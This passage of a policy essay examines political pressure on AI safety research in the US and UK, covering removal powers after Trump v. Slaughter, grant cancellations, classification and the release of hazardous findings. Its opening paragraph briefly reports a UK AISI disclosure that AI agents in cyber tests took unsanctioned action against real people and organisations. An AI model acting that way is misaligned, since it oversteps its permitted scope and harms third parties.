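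The British example suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. UK AISI has disclosed an incident in its own cyber tests in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". But closeness helps the public only if officials use the findings and allow the institute to report them. In Washington, the informal reporting line began after publication had stopped, and without a permanent director the centre is less able to resist pressure.

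### What the *Slaughter* decision changes

Congress has often tried to protect agencies from politics by giving their leaders fixed terms and letting the President remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had dismissed two of its commissioners in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities.

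The majority of six justices reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so he must be able to remove officials who exercise it on his behalf. In their view, the FTC exercises that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court therefore held that Congress could not restrict the President's right to dismiss FTC commissioners. The ruling also lets him remove the heads of many other "independent agencies" at will, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026).

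The decision changes little for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department and was never independent in this sense. It matters more for proposals to create an independent AI regulator. If Congress set up a commission that could license models or fine developers, the President could probably dismiss its members over a report he disliked.

A body that only studies models and reports its findings might be different. The justices left open how far executive power extends, and they contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. They also did not decide the status of the Federal Reserve. Congress could therefore try to protect a small research office, perhaps by placing it in the legislative branch beside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the President cannot remove. Such an office could publish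 assessments, but a court might treat large-scale grant-making as an executive task.

Congress can still write an agency's duties into law. Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate CAISSI from political influence. After *Slaughter*, a statute would do more for independence by requiring the centre to publish each unclassified assessment by a set deadline than by trying to protect the director's job. A new director would have to follow the same rule, and an administration that wanted secrecy would have to break the law openly or persuade Congress to change it.

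The Federation of American Scientists sees *Slaughter* and a 2024 ruling that courts need not defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws as reasons to rely more on private auditors under federal supervision. But the clearinghouse it proposes would be a federal body, so the President might be able to control its leaders. Its independence would depend more on neutral rules for assigning auditors and on income that does not need a yearly vote in Congress.

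### Cancelled and redirected grants

Trouble at CAISSI directly affects outside researchers who rely on it for a contract or for access to a model. It doesn't automatically affect university teams with NSF grants, because NSF is a separate agency, but NSF has had serious problems of its own.

In April 2026 the White House dismissed every member of the National Science Board, the body of 24 scientific experts that helps set NSF's policy. Members serve six-year terms, and the board has existed since the 1950s, according to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026). NSF had already gone a year without a confirmed director and lost about a third of its staff. Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reported that the dismissals left NSF with no board, director or deputy director.

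In spring 2025 NSF also cancelled more than 1,500 active grants, many on diversity or misinformation, after announcing that such work no longer fitted its priorities. Most of these grants did not fund studies of dual-use models, but the boundary between such studies and misinformation research is unclear. An experiment on how chatbots persuade people with inaccurate claims, like the one UK AISI helped to run, could look like misinformation research to an official searching for grants to cancel.

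A government can also end a grant over a dispute unrelated to the research. In April 2025 the administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands about how it was run. According to the court ruling in Harvard's lawsuit that September, the government ended a $12 million grant for defence research on emerging biological threats, even though an official at the funding agency had called Harvard's team the programme's best performer. Judge Allison Burroughs held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the university, and the government appealed. A team studying whether AI helps people make pathogens could lose its funding in the same way.

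Winning in court may not save a project. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, go ahead with hundreds of grant cancellations while a lawsuit proceeded. It indicated that researchers seeking their grant money should go to a specialised court, which can generally award compensation but not order an agency to keep funding the work. A laboratory's staff might have left by the time it received compensation.

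The best-documented case of redirection in AI safety was a change of terms, with nothing cancelled. Wired reported in March 2025, in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models*, that NIST had sent new terms to outside members of its safety consortium. These dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills expected of members and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The members were partners, not grant-holders, but a grant applicant who reads such terms will probably propose different research.

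These cases show that US political leaders sometimes stop research that reviewers have approved. No one has measured how many researchers avoid sensitive AI topics as a result.

### When may a government keep research secret?

Some findings should not be public, such as exact instructions for getting past a model's safeguards on nerve agents. It is hard to give the government the power to withhold such details without also letting it bury embarrassing results.

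The main American rule is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1985. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government should classify information from federally funded work of this kind at universities and laboratories if national security requires control. Otherwise it should leave the research unrestricted, unless a statute requires something else.

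The 1985 policy gives outside researchers a protection that CAISSI's employees lack. Officials could pause the centre's reports without classifying them because its staff work for the government. They would depart from the policy if they told a university to withhold an unclassified, grant-funded study. But the directive is not a law, applies "to the maximum extent possible" and lets the government impose limits by contract on work that is not fundamental research.

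US export rules largely exempt research that scientists are free to publish. If the funder can veto publication, the university may need an export licence before sharing some of the technology with a foreign student. Many universities therefore refuse contracts that include a veto, which could leave sensitive AI studies to contractors.

The June 2026 executive order relies more on classification. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the agency's classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd's office notes. Researchers who join that work will need security clearances and must accept the agency's limits on what they publish.

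A choice between secrecy and openness can be too crude, as a case from biology shows. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked scientists to leave out of two papers the details of how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials wanted to share the details with scientists who needed them, but had no workable system for it. The board changed its mind after reviewing revised versions, and journals published both papers in 2012.

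US policy on such research has since become less settled. A policy issued in 2024 required institutions to identify risky experiments and plan how to reduce the dangers, including those of communicating the results. For computer-based research that might help design a dangerous pathogen, it recommended oversight but did not require it. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to pause federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. Unclear rules can delay researchers who test AI models with harmless biological tasks, because a university's lawyers may not know whether an experiment needs approval.

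### Ways to release a hazardous finding

Researchers and funders can choose between four broad ways of releasing a result.

| Method | What other scientists can check | Where it works best | How a funder could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The methods, data and conclusions | Measurement methods and most mitigations | It has little room for suppression |
| Delayed release | Everything, once the delay ends | A flaw that someone can fix | By extending the delay repeatedly |
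| Summary | Little beyond the main conclusion | Tests whose details would help an attacker | By leaving out unwelcome results |
| Restricted sharing | The full study, if they pass a security check | Dangerous instructions and secret test questions | By admitting only friendly reviewers |

Delaying publication is most useful when somebody can act on the finding in the meantime. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. The same approach suits a new way around a closed model's filters. It does little for a weakness in an open-weight model, although hospitals or network operators could use the time to prepare.

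A funder can also publish the result and hold back only the dangerous part. Maiwald and colleagues did this with their filtered protein models, so readers could judge how weak the safeguard was without getting the tools to break it. But withholding that part makes the experiment hard for other scientists to repeat.

UK AISI releases only selected results. In a 2024 description of its approach to evaluations, it said it would withhold proprietary, sensitive and security-related information and keep details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor models to its tests. Its first published results, in May 2024, disguised the models' names. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later provided its "first public analysis" of trends across two years of tests. These summaries show the public the direction of progress, but a hospital can't use them to choose between products when they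 don't name the models.

UK AISI's approach depends heavily on trust in the people who choose which results to publish. That trust would be easier to give if the institute publicly listed every completed study, including those with withheld findings, and gave the general reason for withholding them. A panel of security-cleared scientists from outside the department could review those decisions. Readers would then know how many results were missing, and officials would find it harder to hide a politically awkward report among dangerous ones.

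### Which safeguards protect researchers?

**Peer review** has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence mainly concerns scientific quality rather than political independence. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) found that, among more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, so reviewers seemed to identify some of the more influential work. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, and those who reviewed the same application showed almost no agreement. When reviewers disagree that much, an official can overrule them and still claim to be choosing on merit.

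An executive order of August 2025 gave US officials more control over research grants. It directed agencies to have political appointees review grants, treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory, and add terms that would let agencies cancel grants that no longer suited their priorities. Peer review protects researchers from political selection only if officials must follow it or at least explain publicly why they did not.

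**Arm's-length funding** separates ministers from decisions about individual projects. British law recognises this as the Haldane principle, under which decisions on research proposals are best made after evaluating their quality, for example by peer review. The principle applies to UKRI, the national funding body. UK AISI is part of a government department, so its grant-holders have less distance from ministers. ARIA has stronger legal protection than either in one respect, because ministers cannot dissolve it in its first ten years.

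Arm's-length bodies can still give in to pressure. In 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, publicly criticised members of a UKRI advisory group on diversity over their social media posts, and UKRI suspended the group. An investigation cleared the members, and Donelan's department later paid one of them £15,000 in damages. In the United States, the members of the National Science Board were dismissed despite their fixed terms.

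There is some evidence that governments interfere when they have control. Yazahmeidi and Holman (2007), in *A Survey of Suppression of Public Health Information by Australian Governments*, questioned 302 academics about their work over the previous five and a half years. About 21% said a government had suppressed some of their research, most often by sanitising, delaying or prohibiting publication. Fewer than half of those approached replied, and academics with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the survey suggests the danger is not limited to one country or administration.

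**Multi-year funding** lets researchers go longer between having to please the funder. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists on long, flexible awards from a private institute with similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants. Those on long awards produced nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1%. The study measured creativity, and nobody has shown that longer grants make scientists more willing to criticise a government. The benefit also depends on the cancellation terms. A four-year grant that either side can end with 30 working days' notice, as in the template for the Alignment Project, provides much less than four years of security.

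Having several national funders can keep findings from being blocked if the funders make their decisions separately. Suppose three governments each have a 30% chance of blocking an embarrassing finding, and their decisions are independent. If each pays for its own study, the chance that all three block the finding is 2.7% (0.3³). If they pay for one study together and each can veto publication, the chance that the finding is blocked is 66% (1 − 0.7³). A pooled fund should therefore never give every partner a veto.

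In a small example from 2026, UK AISI's findings still appeared when the US centre stopped reporting on American models. Transformer observed that OpenAI and Anthropic both listed weaknesses that UK AISI had found in their new models, but none from the American centre. But the governments are not fully independent of each other. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could press them to limit a foreign institute's access.

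**A contractual right to publish** is the most direct protection against suppression, and a university has won a court case over publication restrictions at least once. NIH offered Stanford University a contract for artificial heart research on the condition that the university get approval before publishing preliminary results. Stanford refused the condition and sued after losing the contract. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge ruled that the restriction violated the university's freedom of speech. This was one trial court's decision, and a court today might rule differently on weapons research.

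For AI research, the contract could give the government 30 days to identify specific hazardous passages and allow publication if the government does not respond. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could settle disputes within another 30 days. The contract should also prevent the government from ending the grant because of a lawful publication, since researchers who could lose their next payment for publishing are still under pressure. A non-profit with three employees would need a quick and cheap way to resolve disputes because, unlike Stanford, it could not afford a lawsuit.
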